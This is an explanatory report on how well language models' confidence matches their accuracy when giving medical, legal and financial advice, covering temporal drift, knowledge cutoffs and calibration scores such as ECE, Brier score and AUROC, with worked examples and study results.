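# Calibration under uncertainty and robustness to temporal drift in language models that give high-stakes advice

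## What do calibration and temporal drift mean for a model that gives advice?

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a system is and how often it is right. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if rain falls on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so a single dry day doesn't show whether the forecaster is well calibrated. Temporal drift is change over time in the facts, the questions people ask or the system itself that alters how often the system's answers are right.

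Both properties matter for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) and adding it to the text. Millions of people now ask these models questions, including some about medicines, eviction notices and pensions. Advice is high-stakes when someone may act on it and a mistake can do serious or lasting damage to their health, legal position or finances. The stakes depend more on how the answer is used than on the wording. For example, the maximum daily dose of a painkiller is high-stakes advice if the person asking has already taken six tablets, but not if they are answering a pub quiz.

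Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the usual formal definition, under which a model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated but not much help, because its confidence doesn't show which answers to distrust. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that of two models that are both right 90% of the time, the one whose confidence tracks its correctness is much more useful, since low confidence warns users of likely errors. That seems right, but calibration alone doesn't provide this warning. Confidence must also be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, a property that researchers call discrimination and score separately.

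### Why a confident mistake does more harm

Suppose a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a child of a certain weight, and the model answers with twice the safe dose. If the reply sounds certain, the parent may well give that amount, but if it adds that the dose depends on the strength of the syrup and that the parent should check the label, the parent will probably check and have a chance to catch the error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite user research that suggests people are likely to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and to double-check a correct one that sounds hesitant. Non-experts cannot easily spot a wrong dose, so the tone of the reply may be their only warning.

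Legal deadlines leave even less room for recovery. Inland Fireworks, a business in Parkes, Australia, asked ChatGPT how to challenge the seizure of $80,000 worth of its fireworks before the New South Wales Industrial Relations Commission. According to the ABC News report that Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* is based on, the chatbot supplied an address that did not exist. The firm emailed its application there a day before the deadline and got no notice that delivery had failed. The commissioner refused to treat the application as valid or to allow more time, so the firm also faced an estimated cost of more than $100,000 to have the fireworks destroyed. The error had nothing to do with drift, but if the reply had marked the address as uncertain, the firm might have checked it on the commission's website.

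Hedging on every answer doesn't solve the problem, because a model that sends every user to a professional gives the same signal for a dose it nearly always gets right as for one it gets right half the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count this as a calibration failure too. Abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the information is insufficient, also helps only when it is selective. Kalai and colleagues, whose work Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite, pointed out that most benchmarks (standard test sets) discourage abstention by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that sometimes abstains.

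### Where the confidence figure comes from

Confidence is the probability a system assigns to its answer being right. Language models have no single agreed measure of confidence, and researchers usually obtain it in one of three ways, which *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask in the prompt how certain it is. The model then writes "80%" or "fairly sure" next to its answer. This stated confidence is available on almost any task, and users can read it. But it is generated text and shifts with the phrasing of the prompt. It may also be inaccurate either because the model has no usable signal of its own uncertainty or because it has one but expresses it badly.

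Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, not from any confidence it states in words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. Longer answers tend to get smaller products, so researchers often adjust for length by taking the nth root, where n is the number of tokens. Here the cube root is about 0.88. The adjusted score still measures how likely that exact wording was, although a correct dose can be worded in several ways.

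The two methods can also be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lets the model begin to write a confidence figure, stops it after "0." and reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow. The confidence is the average of the midpoints of the digits' ranges, weighted by those probabilities. If the digit 9 has probability 0.6 and the digit 8 has 0.4, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85, or 0.91.

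The remaining method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. If eight out of ten answers match, the confidence is 80%. The method relies on the idea that a confident model should give stable answers, and it needs no access to the model's internals. However, answers can agree and still be wrong. If the training data contained one dosing rule thousands of times, the model may repeat that rule ten times out of ten, even if regulators have since withdrawn it.

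Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, so a claim that a model "is calibrated" is of little use unless it specifies which kind of confidence was measured. For some leading models, outside testers have fewer measures to choose from. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities whenever the model's reasoning mode is on, and they cannot turn that mode off on GPT-6 Astra. Anyone outside OpenAI who wants to test that model's calibration has to rely on what it writes.

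### Uncertainty that information would remove, and uncertainty that would stay

A model can be right to express doubt for two reasons. One is that it lacks information someone could supply, such as the current guideline or the patient's kidney function. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty. The other, called aleatoric uncertainty, is that no available document or test would settle the question. For example, nobody can say in advance whether a given patient will be among the one in fifty who react badly to a drug, or how a judge will exercise discretion. In these cases, the best possible answer is still a probability.

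The usual scores treat epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty alike, though they call for different responses. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend further training or a document search for epistemic uncertainty, and abstention for aleatoric. Their division fits advice imperfectly, because they class the uncertainty in vague questions as irreducible when an adviser can often reduce it by asking for details. For example, an adviser can't give a good answer to "Can I take ibuprofen with my other tablets?" until the person lists the tablets, but may then be able to give a very good one. When doubt would remain whatever the adviser asked, refusing to answer is often worse than giving the odds, since the person has to decide anyway. For advice, a more useful division is whether anyone could obtain the missing information before the person has to decide. Experiments would have to test whether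 a model's confidence changes when it receives that information.

### Training, the knowledge cutoff and retrieval

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection and picks up facts as it does so. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant. Anthropic describes this sequence for its model Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026. After training, the model's internal numbers stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, even as the world changes.

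The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. Coverage of the last months before it is also thin, because people go on writing about an event long after it happens. Anthropic therefore publishes a "reliable" cutoff, the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, alongside the date on which the training data end. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives February 2025 as the reliable cutoff, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. A rule that changed in May 2025 falls between the two dates.

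Newer models have later cutoffs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 30 April 2026, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four current models. But a cutoff's effect on advice depends on how long before the question it falls, and that gap grows for as long as people use the model. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 with a June 2026 cutoff. Anthropic has promised not to retire it before September 2027, by which time its knowledge will be more than a year old.

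Retrieval is the standard way to give a model information from after its training cutoff. When a question comes in, software searches the web or a database and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model answers. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra with both web search and file search. Retrieval doesn't change the model itself, so the answer is current only if the search runs and finds the rule now in force, and the model follows that rule over what it learned in training. For any test, a model with search is a different system from the same model without it.

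### Three kinds of temporal drift

The most obvious kind of drift is a change in the correct answer. When a health authority revises a guideline or a parliament raises a threshold, a reply that was right in March can be wrong in June. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) defines a fact as drifted, for a given model, if the recorded answer now differs from the recorded answer at the model's cutoff. Suppose B coached a team from 2020 to 2023, when C took over. The fact has drifted for a model with a 2022 cutoff, so the reply "B" is a superseded answer, meaning one that was correct but has since been replaced. The same reply from a model with a 2024 cutoff is an ordinary mistake, because the answer was already C at that cutoff.

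The definition depends only on dates, so it applies whether or not the model learned the old answer. An answer's as-of date is the date for which it must be correct. In law, that date may be in the past. Someone disputing a 2023 tax bill needs the 2023 rules, even if they have since changed.

The mix of questions can also change while the facts stay the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI systems degrade, gives the example of a diagnostic model trained when a disease was rare and then used during an outbreak. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be a new benefit scheme that brings in thousands of people with unusual circumstances. Each question has the same correct answer as before, but more of the questions are hard, so average accuracy falls.

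The system itself can also change. A developer may replace the model but keep its name, or keep the model and change the software around it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. It assembles the prompt, calls search tools and processes the reply. A new standing instruction to be brief could suddenly remove the caveats from medical answers. OpenAI lets developers lock in a fixed version of a model, called a snapshot, but the harness can still change.

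Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 took a radiology training exam twice, several months apart, and gave a different answer to 25.5% of the questions the second time. This figure doesn't measure decline, because chatbots' answers vary between runs even on the same day, and a changed answer may be a better one. But it does mean that a test result for a named product can go out of date without any announcement.

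### Calibrated on release day, overconfident a year later

Calibration measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so a model can become miscalibrated when the facts change, even if the model doesn't. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions on its release day, each with 90% confidence, and gets 900 right. Over the next year, new rules make a tenth of those 900 answers wrong. If the model then gives the same answers with the same confidence, 810 are right, and it is overconfident by nine percentage points. In general, if a model starts out calibrated with accuracy a, and a fraction d of its correct answers go out of date, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by a × d.

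Average accuracy can hide a much larger drop on one topic. Suppose all 90 of the superseded answers concern tax thresholds that reset every January, and the test has 100 such questions. Accuracy on those questions falls from 90% to zero, while accuracy on the other 900 stays at 90%. A user who asks about one of these thresholds will get a wrong answer, and the model will still be 90% confident in it.

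A change in the mix of questions can do similar damage, but a model has some protection if its confidence reflects the type of question. Suppose a model is right on 95% of routine questions and 70% of complicated ones, but gives 90% confidence on all of them. With four routine questions to each complicated one, its accuracy is 90% and it looks perfectly calibrated. At an even split, its accuracy drops to 82.5%. If it had given 95% confidence on routine questions and 70% on complicated ones, it would have stayed calibrated under any mix of the two.

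When a model's confidence stops matching its accuracy, researchers call it calibration drift, and they saw it in medical models before chatbots. Guan and colleagues describe a study that followed seven statistical models for predicting acute kidney injury over nine years. The models' predicted probabilities diverged from the true rates as the injury's frequency and its links to the predictors changed. A hospital that checked only how well the models ranked patients by risk would have missed this, because the ranking stayed about as good as before.

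A model is robust to temporal drift to the extent that it stays right as things change, or becomes less confident where it is no longer right. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether existing methods could detect outdated facts in six small open models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, using questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. Methods that rely on uncertainty, consistency or signals of correctness scored 0.49 to 0.56 at picking out the facts that had changed, where 0.5 is chance. The models are old and none of the questions were medical or legal, so the numbers may not carry over to current systems. The mechanism probably does, at least in part, because nothing in a fixed model registers that a law has changed. Without an update or a search, a model can at most lower its confidence on the kinds of facts that tend to change, and lower it further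 as its cutoff gets older.

### What makes something an evaluation target

"The model should know its limits" is too vague to test. It becomes an evaluation target, which a system can be shown to meet or miss, once it specifies a property, a score, a test population and a time span. For example, a target could require that the stated confidence of a given chatbot, with web search on, has an average squared error below a fixed threshold on questions that adults in England ask about over-the-counter medicines, in every month of the first year after release. If the target doesn't specify the population, a developer can pass using exam questions even though the model fails on the questions patients actually type. Without a time span, the developer can treat a pass on release day as evidence for the whole year, even if the guidelines changed during it.

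Developers do not yet routinely publish calibration results, even at release. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, but none reported calibration. They present the review as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's GPT-4 report did include calibration and documented how post-training affected it, but later releases dropped the practice.

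## How is calibration scored, and what does each score miss?

The most common score for calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a tester sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on up to 100%. In each bin, the tester compares the average confidence with the share of answers that were right. The ECE is the average of these gaps, with fuller bins counting for more:

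ECE = Σ (n/N) × |a − c|

Here n is the number of answers in a bin, N is the total number of answers, a is the bin's accuracy, c is its average confidence, and Σ is the sum over all bins. An ECE of 0 is perfect, and an ECE of 0.18 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 18 percentage points on average.

Imagine two advisers who give the same answers to 100 questions and get 70 right. Adviser A gives every answer 70% confidence. Adviser B gives 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 are right. Both have an ECE of 0, but only B's clients can tell which answers to check. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that high accuracy also makes a low ECE easy to get. A model that is right 97% of the time and always claims 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.03.

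ECE can favour the less useful forecaster. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance has an ECE of 0. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to everyone else, but gets a worse ECE of about 0.01. This is partly because 20% of the front-runners won, rather than the 10% forecast.

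### Why the Brier and logarithmic scores reward honesty

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It compares confidence with the outcome one answer at a time:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

In this formula, c is the confidence in a single answer, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. Adviser A scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21, and Adviser B scores 0.15, so the Brier score distinguishes the two advisers where ECE does not. The better-informed forecaster in the conclave also has a lower Brier score, by 0.0085 to 0.0099.

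The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the adviser gave to what actually happened:

Log score = (1/N) × Σ [y × log c + (1 − y) × log(1 − c)]

This score is never above zero, so testers often flip its sign and call the result log loss, where lower is better. With natural logarithms, A's log loss is 0.61 and B's is 0.46.

The two scores differ most on extreme confidence. A single answer can add at most 1 to the Brier sum, but the log loss for a wrong answer is 2.3 at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and infinite at 100%. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. The model's log loss would be infinite unless the tester capped its confidence below 100%, for example at 99%, and the result would then depend heavily on the cap.

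Both scores are strictly proper, which means that an adviser gets the best expected score by reporting their real belief and a worse one by reporting anything else. Say an adviser believes an answer has a 70% chance of being right and is deciding what confidence r to report. The expected Brier penalty is

0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r² = (r − 0.7)² + 0.21

If an adviser believes an outcome has probability q and reports r, its expected Brier penalty is (r − q)² + q(1 − q). The adviser can't change the second term by changing its report, and the first is zero only when r = q, so reporting its actual belief minimizes the expected penalty. For example, an adviser that is 70% confident has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.30 if it claims 100%. The expected log score, q log r + (1 − q) log(1 − r), is also highest when r = q.

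Squaring the gap between confidence and outcome means an adviser scores best, on average, by reporting its true chance of being right. Suppose that chance is 70% and the adviser reports confidence r. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, its expected value would be 0.7 × (1 − r) + 0.3 × r, or 0.7 − 0.4r. This falls as r rises, so the adviser would do best by claiming 100%.

ECE isn't proper, because an adviser can get a perfect score without reporting its real beliefs about each answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) showed this with a simulation in which questions varied in difficulty and half of all answers were right. An estimator that gave every answer 50% confidence got an ECE of 0.00 but a Brier score of 0.25, which 50% confidence gets whether an answer is right or wrong. Training a model only to lower its ECE could produce that estimator. In *Beyond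 Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models on a reward that combined correctness with a Brier score. This substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy high, whereas rewarding correctness alone often made calibration worse.

Even a proper score of confidence doesn't measure the quality of the advice. An adviser who is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score of 0, so any calibration result needs an accuracy figure next to it.

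### Splitting the Brier score into parts

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score can be split into three parts, which Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, write as:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, the tester groups together answers with the same confidence. If c is a group's confidence, a is its accuracy and A is the accuracy over all answers, then:

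- Reliability = Σ (n/N) × (c − a)². This is calibration error with the gaps squared, so despite its name, lower is better.
- Resolution = Σ (n/N) × (a − A)². It is high when the groups differ a lot in accuracy, and it lowers the Brier score.
- Uncertainty = A × (1 − A). It depends only on overall accuracy and is largest when half the answers are right.

The split is exact when every answer in a group has the same confidence, and approximate when a group covers a range.

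Now suppose the rules change, so that only 36 of the 60 answers B gave with 90% confidence are still right. The other 40 answers are unaffected. A gives the same answers as B, so both advisers are now right on 52 of the 100 questions.

| | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 70 | 52 | 52 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.054 |
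| Resolution | 0 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Uncertainty | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.150 | 0.282 | 0.294 |
| Log loss | 0.611 | 0.464 | 0.763 | 0.860 |

B's Brier score rises by 0.144. Worse calibration accounts for 0.054 of the rise, lost resolution for 0.050 and the drop in overall accuracy for 0.040. A developer could recover the 0.054 by correcting the confidence figures alone. Relabelling B's 90% answers as 60% would lower the score to 0.24, but getting it back to 0.15 would require new answers, or at least a way to tell which of the old ones are out of date.

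Both advisers have an ECE of 0.18 after the change, so anyone monitoring a live system by ECE alone would see no difference between them. By the Brier score and log loss, B has gone from clearly better than A to slightly worse. The change affected the answers on which B was most confident, and a 30-point gap on 60 answers produces a larger penalty, when squared, than an 18-point gap on 100.

In weather forecasting, the uncertainty part measures how variable the weather is, which no forecaster can influence. When the forecast is about a model's own answers, this part depends on the model's accuracy, so it can fall because the model got worse. If accuracy fell from 50% to 10%, for example, the uncertainty part would fall from 0.25 to 0.09.

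### Whether confidence ranks the answers

AUROC, the usual score for discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Before the change, B has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which make 2,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,296 pairs and ties in 708, so B's AUROC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or 0.79. It falls to 0.60 after the change. A's AUROC is 0.5 both before and after, because all of A's answers tie.

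Only the order of the confidence figures affects AUROC. If B halved every figure, the AUROC would stay the same but the calibration would be ruined. Calibration can also improve while AUROC stays low. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two small open models from 2024 on medical exam questions and applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores for the options by one fixed number to reduce extreme confidence. For the Arabic-focused model Jais, this cut the ECE on English questions from 0.24 to 0.04, but the AUROC was only 0.60, and scaling couldn't raise it. Most of the rescaled confidences were close to the model's low overall accuracy, which made Jais similar to adviser A.

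A curve of error against share answered is more informative than either number for a developer deciding which questions a model should answer. The tester sorts the answers by confidence, keeps the most confident 10%, 20% and so on, and plots the error rate for each group. Before the change, B's error rate is 10% if it answers only the 60 confident questions and 30% if it answers all 100. After the change, the rates are 40% and 48%, so abstaining on the rest lowers the error rate by 8 percentage points instead of 20.

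In Mariya's test, the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, got 43.9% of all English questions wrong, but only 9.8% of the fifth of questions it was most confident about. Its raw confidence was badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.39, but was still good enough for choosing which questions to answer.

Researchers sometimes summarize the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, report this area alongside the other scores for Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions, and the best way to ask for confidence depends on the score used. Asking in a separate step after the answer gave a better AUROC than asking together with the answer (0.959 against 0.937) and a smaller area under the curve, but a worse Brier score (0.061 against 0.049) and a worse ECE. The model made only eight errors, so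 these differences may be noise, but a method can improve the ranking of answers while making the confidence figures less accurate.

### Counting confident mistakes

The unsafe confident error rate (UCER) is the share of all answers that are wrong and given with confidence at or above a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, B's rate is 6% before the rules change and 24% after. A's rate is zero both times because A's confidence never exceeds 70%, even though A gets 48 questions wrong after the change. A developer could also get a rate of zero by capping every confidence figure at 79%.

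Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, used this measure on 500 medical exam questions. In one test they replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which then counted as correct. GPT-5 (2025) had a much lower UCER than GPT-4o (2024), 0.186 against 0.428, but a higher ECE, 0.600 against 0.486. GPT-5 picked a wrong option more often (on 81% of questions against 62%), but its average confidence was lower (69% against 86%), so fewer of its errors reached the confidence threshold.

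Which result matters more depends on how people use the answers. If a hospital's software showed doctors only the answers with confidence above 80%, UCER would be close to a count of the errors they saw. If patients read every answer, a wrong one with 75% confidence could still persuade them, so GPT-5's lower UCER would be less reassuring.

UCER also combines how often a model is wrong with how confident it is when wrong. *Confident but Unreliable*, a 2026 audit of six models that read brain scans, separates the two. The most accurate model had the lowest rate of confident errors, at 33% of the questions it answered, but only because it made fewer errors overall. When it was wrong, its average confidence was 97%, the highest of the six, so a doctor would have had almost no warning of its mistakes.

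UCER also does not distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) uses a narrower measure, "dangerous overconfidence", which counts only errors that are both confident and clinically risky. This measure is closer to what matters for advice, but it requires someone to judge the risk of every wrong option in advance.

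### When answering beats abstaining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary accuracy scoring rewards guessing because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most, so developers who train a model to do well on such tests are training it to guess.

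Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Choose a threshold t, and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, where p is the chance of being right. When expanded, both sides contain −pt, so the condition simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so one mistake cancels the points from nine right answers.

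Under that rule, B's 60 confident answers break even before the change because the 54 correct answers gain one point each and the 6 wrong ones lose 9 each. After the change, the 60 answers lose 180 points overall because B still gives them with 90% confidence. The threshold depends on accurate confidence figures, so a system with a sensible abstention rule can become unsafe even if the rule stays the same.

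Kalai and colleagues want the test instructions to state the threshold, so that developers can't dispute the penalty afterwards and the model can adjust to it. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers or abstains appropriately at every threshold. A tester can check this from the model's answers, without asking how confident it is.

For advice, the hard part is choosing the confidence threshold t. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the problem and the user. If a wrong dose is 99 times as bad as a right one is good, t should be 0.99, while a question about which form to download might need only 0.5. Their rule also treats abstaining as harmless, which isn't true for someone with a court deadline tomorrow. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining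 loses s, then answering has the higher expected score when the probability p of being right exceeds (k − s)/(k + 1). With k = 9, raising s from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8.

### Bins, base rates and wording

ECE depends on how the tester draws the bins. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that wide bins can hide errors in opposite directions. If a bin holds 50 answers with 82% confidence and 90% accuracy and another 50 with 88% confidence and 80% accuracy, its average confidence and accuracy are both 85%. Its gap is therefore zero, even though each group is off by eight points.

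Narrow bins, by contrast, can make a model look worse calibrated than it is, because chance alone makes accuracy in a small bin differ from confidence. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at about 70% confidence and the tester splits them into ten bins of ten, the ECE will average about 0.11. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that this bias fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers. It cites a proposal to use the cube root of the number of answers, so eight times as many answers would justify only twice as many bins.

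Models make this harder by using very few confidence values. Across the six main models that Dai and Wang tested, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of stated confidences, which leaves most bins nearly empty. Some newer estimators choose the number of bins automatically, and others, such as *V-ECE* (2026), replace bins with a fitted classifier. But most published figures still use fixed bins, and a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two models' ECEs means little unless the testers used the same bins and many questions.

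Brier scores don't require bins, but they aren't comparable across sets of questions with different base rates, meaning how often the outcome happens. A model that is right on 95% of easy questions and always says 95% scores 0.0475. On harder questions, a model might say 90% on half and 30% on the rest, be perfectly calibrated on both, and score 0.15. Lower scores are better, so the first looks about three times as good, but only the second model's confidence helps distinguish the answers more likely to be wrong.

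The same effect can distort an average over mixed questions. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin flips scores 0.125. One with no skill on the rare events and a modest edge on the coin flips gets a better score, about 0.10. A health adviser that was excellent at recognising rare emergencies could likewise score worse than a mediocre one.

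One remedy is to compare each score with that of a constant forecast on the same questions. In a forecasting test by Li and colleagues, four Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192, only slightly better than the score of about 0.216 for a constant forecast, which ignores the question. Readers also need to check which version of the Brier score a paper uses. Mariya's runs from 0 to 2 because it adds up the errors over all the answer options, so a uniform guess among four options scores 0.75.

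Meyer and colleagues measured how far stated confidence shifts with the wording of the request. They kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence in equivalent ways, for example as the probability of being wrong instead of right. Stated confidence from Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and it crossed an 80% threshold for 4% to 9% of answers. In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet's confidence under two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 across 100 questions. These high correlations don't rule out a shift in level. If a new wording added ten percentage points to every figure, the correlation would be 1 and the ECE could change by 0.10.

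Xia and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, applying ten confidence measures to 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They tried ten rewordings of the instruction to answer and compared confidence when the answer's meaning stayed the same. Confidence was mostly stable, and on the two question sets they report in most detail, stated confidence typically varied by only one or two points.

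The study then sampled several answers to the same question and found that confidence barely changed when the meaning did. For stated confidence, the typical gap between answers that disagreed differed by only three to seven points from the gap between answers that agreed. If a model gives a dose as 5 ml once and 10 ml another time, at most one can be right, and a user would want the model's confidence in the two answers to be very different. The method that ranked best overall was a small classifier that predicts from the question alone whether the model knows the answer, so its confidence was the same whatever the model answered.

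Confidence that stays stable when a question is reworded isn't necessarily a good sign. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that the stated confidence of an open Qwen model moved by only 0.025 when they paraphrased the question, while confidence based on agreement among 16 sampled answers moved by 0.163. The stated confidence was stable because it was nearly always close to 100%. The sampled measure was far better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.825 against 0.559. A test of rewording should therefore also check whether confidence is lower when the answer is wrong.

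All these scores depend on the tester knowing which answers are right. When Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that their automatic system had marked wrong, measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek Flash and from 88% to 92% for Claude Sonnet 5. Before the correction, right answers given with high confidence had counted as overconfidence. An out-of-date answer key also makes a model look overconfident when it confidently gives a new rule, and it gives full marks to a model that confidently repeats the old one.

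## How well calibrated are today's models when the evidence is complete?

To get a baseline, testers use questions that contain everything needed to answer them and whose answers haven't changed. If a model is overconfident even on these, missing facts and new rules will probably make it more so. Most studies find that models are overconfident on average, but by how much depends heavily on the question, the model and how testers measure confidence.

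### Hard questions and easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models answered several sets of questions, including science trivia, reading passages and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. On average, they stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. On the science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

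Logic puzzles differ from trivia in more than difficulty, so the team also built a test called LifeEval that varies difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses their age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for any guess. The average stated probability of being within one year was 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. For 20 years, the average stated probability was 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%.

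Psychologists call overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect, and they described it in people in the 1970s. Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence changing too little with difficulty. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones, but its average confidence falls only from 85% to 65%. With equal numbers of each, its average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so it looks well calibrated overall. But it is overconfident by ten percentage points on the hard questions, where users most need a warning.

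The effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their ECE on LifeEval averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models, although the two groups' guesses were about equally good. The effect was strongest in Claude Haiku 3, from 2024. Its confidence averaged 79.8% when its true chance of being right was 53.0%, and its overconfidence rose by almost one point for every point of added difficulty, which means its confidence hardly changed as questions got harder.

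LifeEval's prompts make calibration easier by showing how hard each question is, since one year is plainly a narrower target than twenty. The models may also have seen the life tables in training. Good results therefore suggest that a model can report published odds, which is useful for questions such as how often a treatment works. They are weaker evidence that it can tell when its own answer to an ordinary-looking question is wrong.

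More reasoning doesn't always help either. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to estimate how much confidence the UN's climate panel had assigned to statements in its reports, from "low" to "very high". When they let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer, its estimates became more overconfident, and its accuracy stopped improving beyond a modest reasoning budget. This test measures how well a model estimates scientists' confidence rather than its own, so it is only indirect evidence about advice.

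### What post-training changes

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report showed that the base model, which had only been pretrained, was better calibrated than the post-trained version, but it did not establish whether the training or the chat format was responsible. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the two effects. It tested the base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and measured confidence from the token probabilities of the four options.

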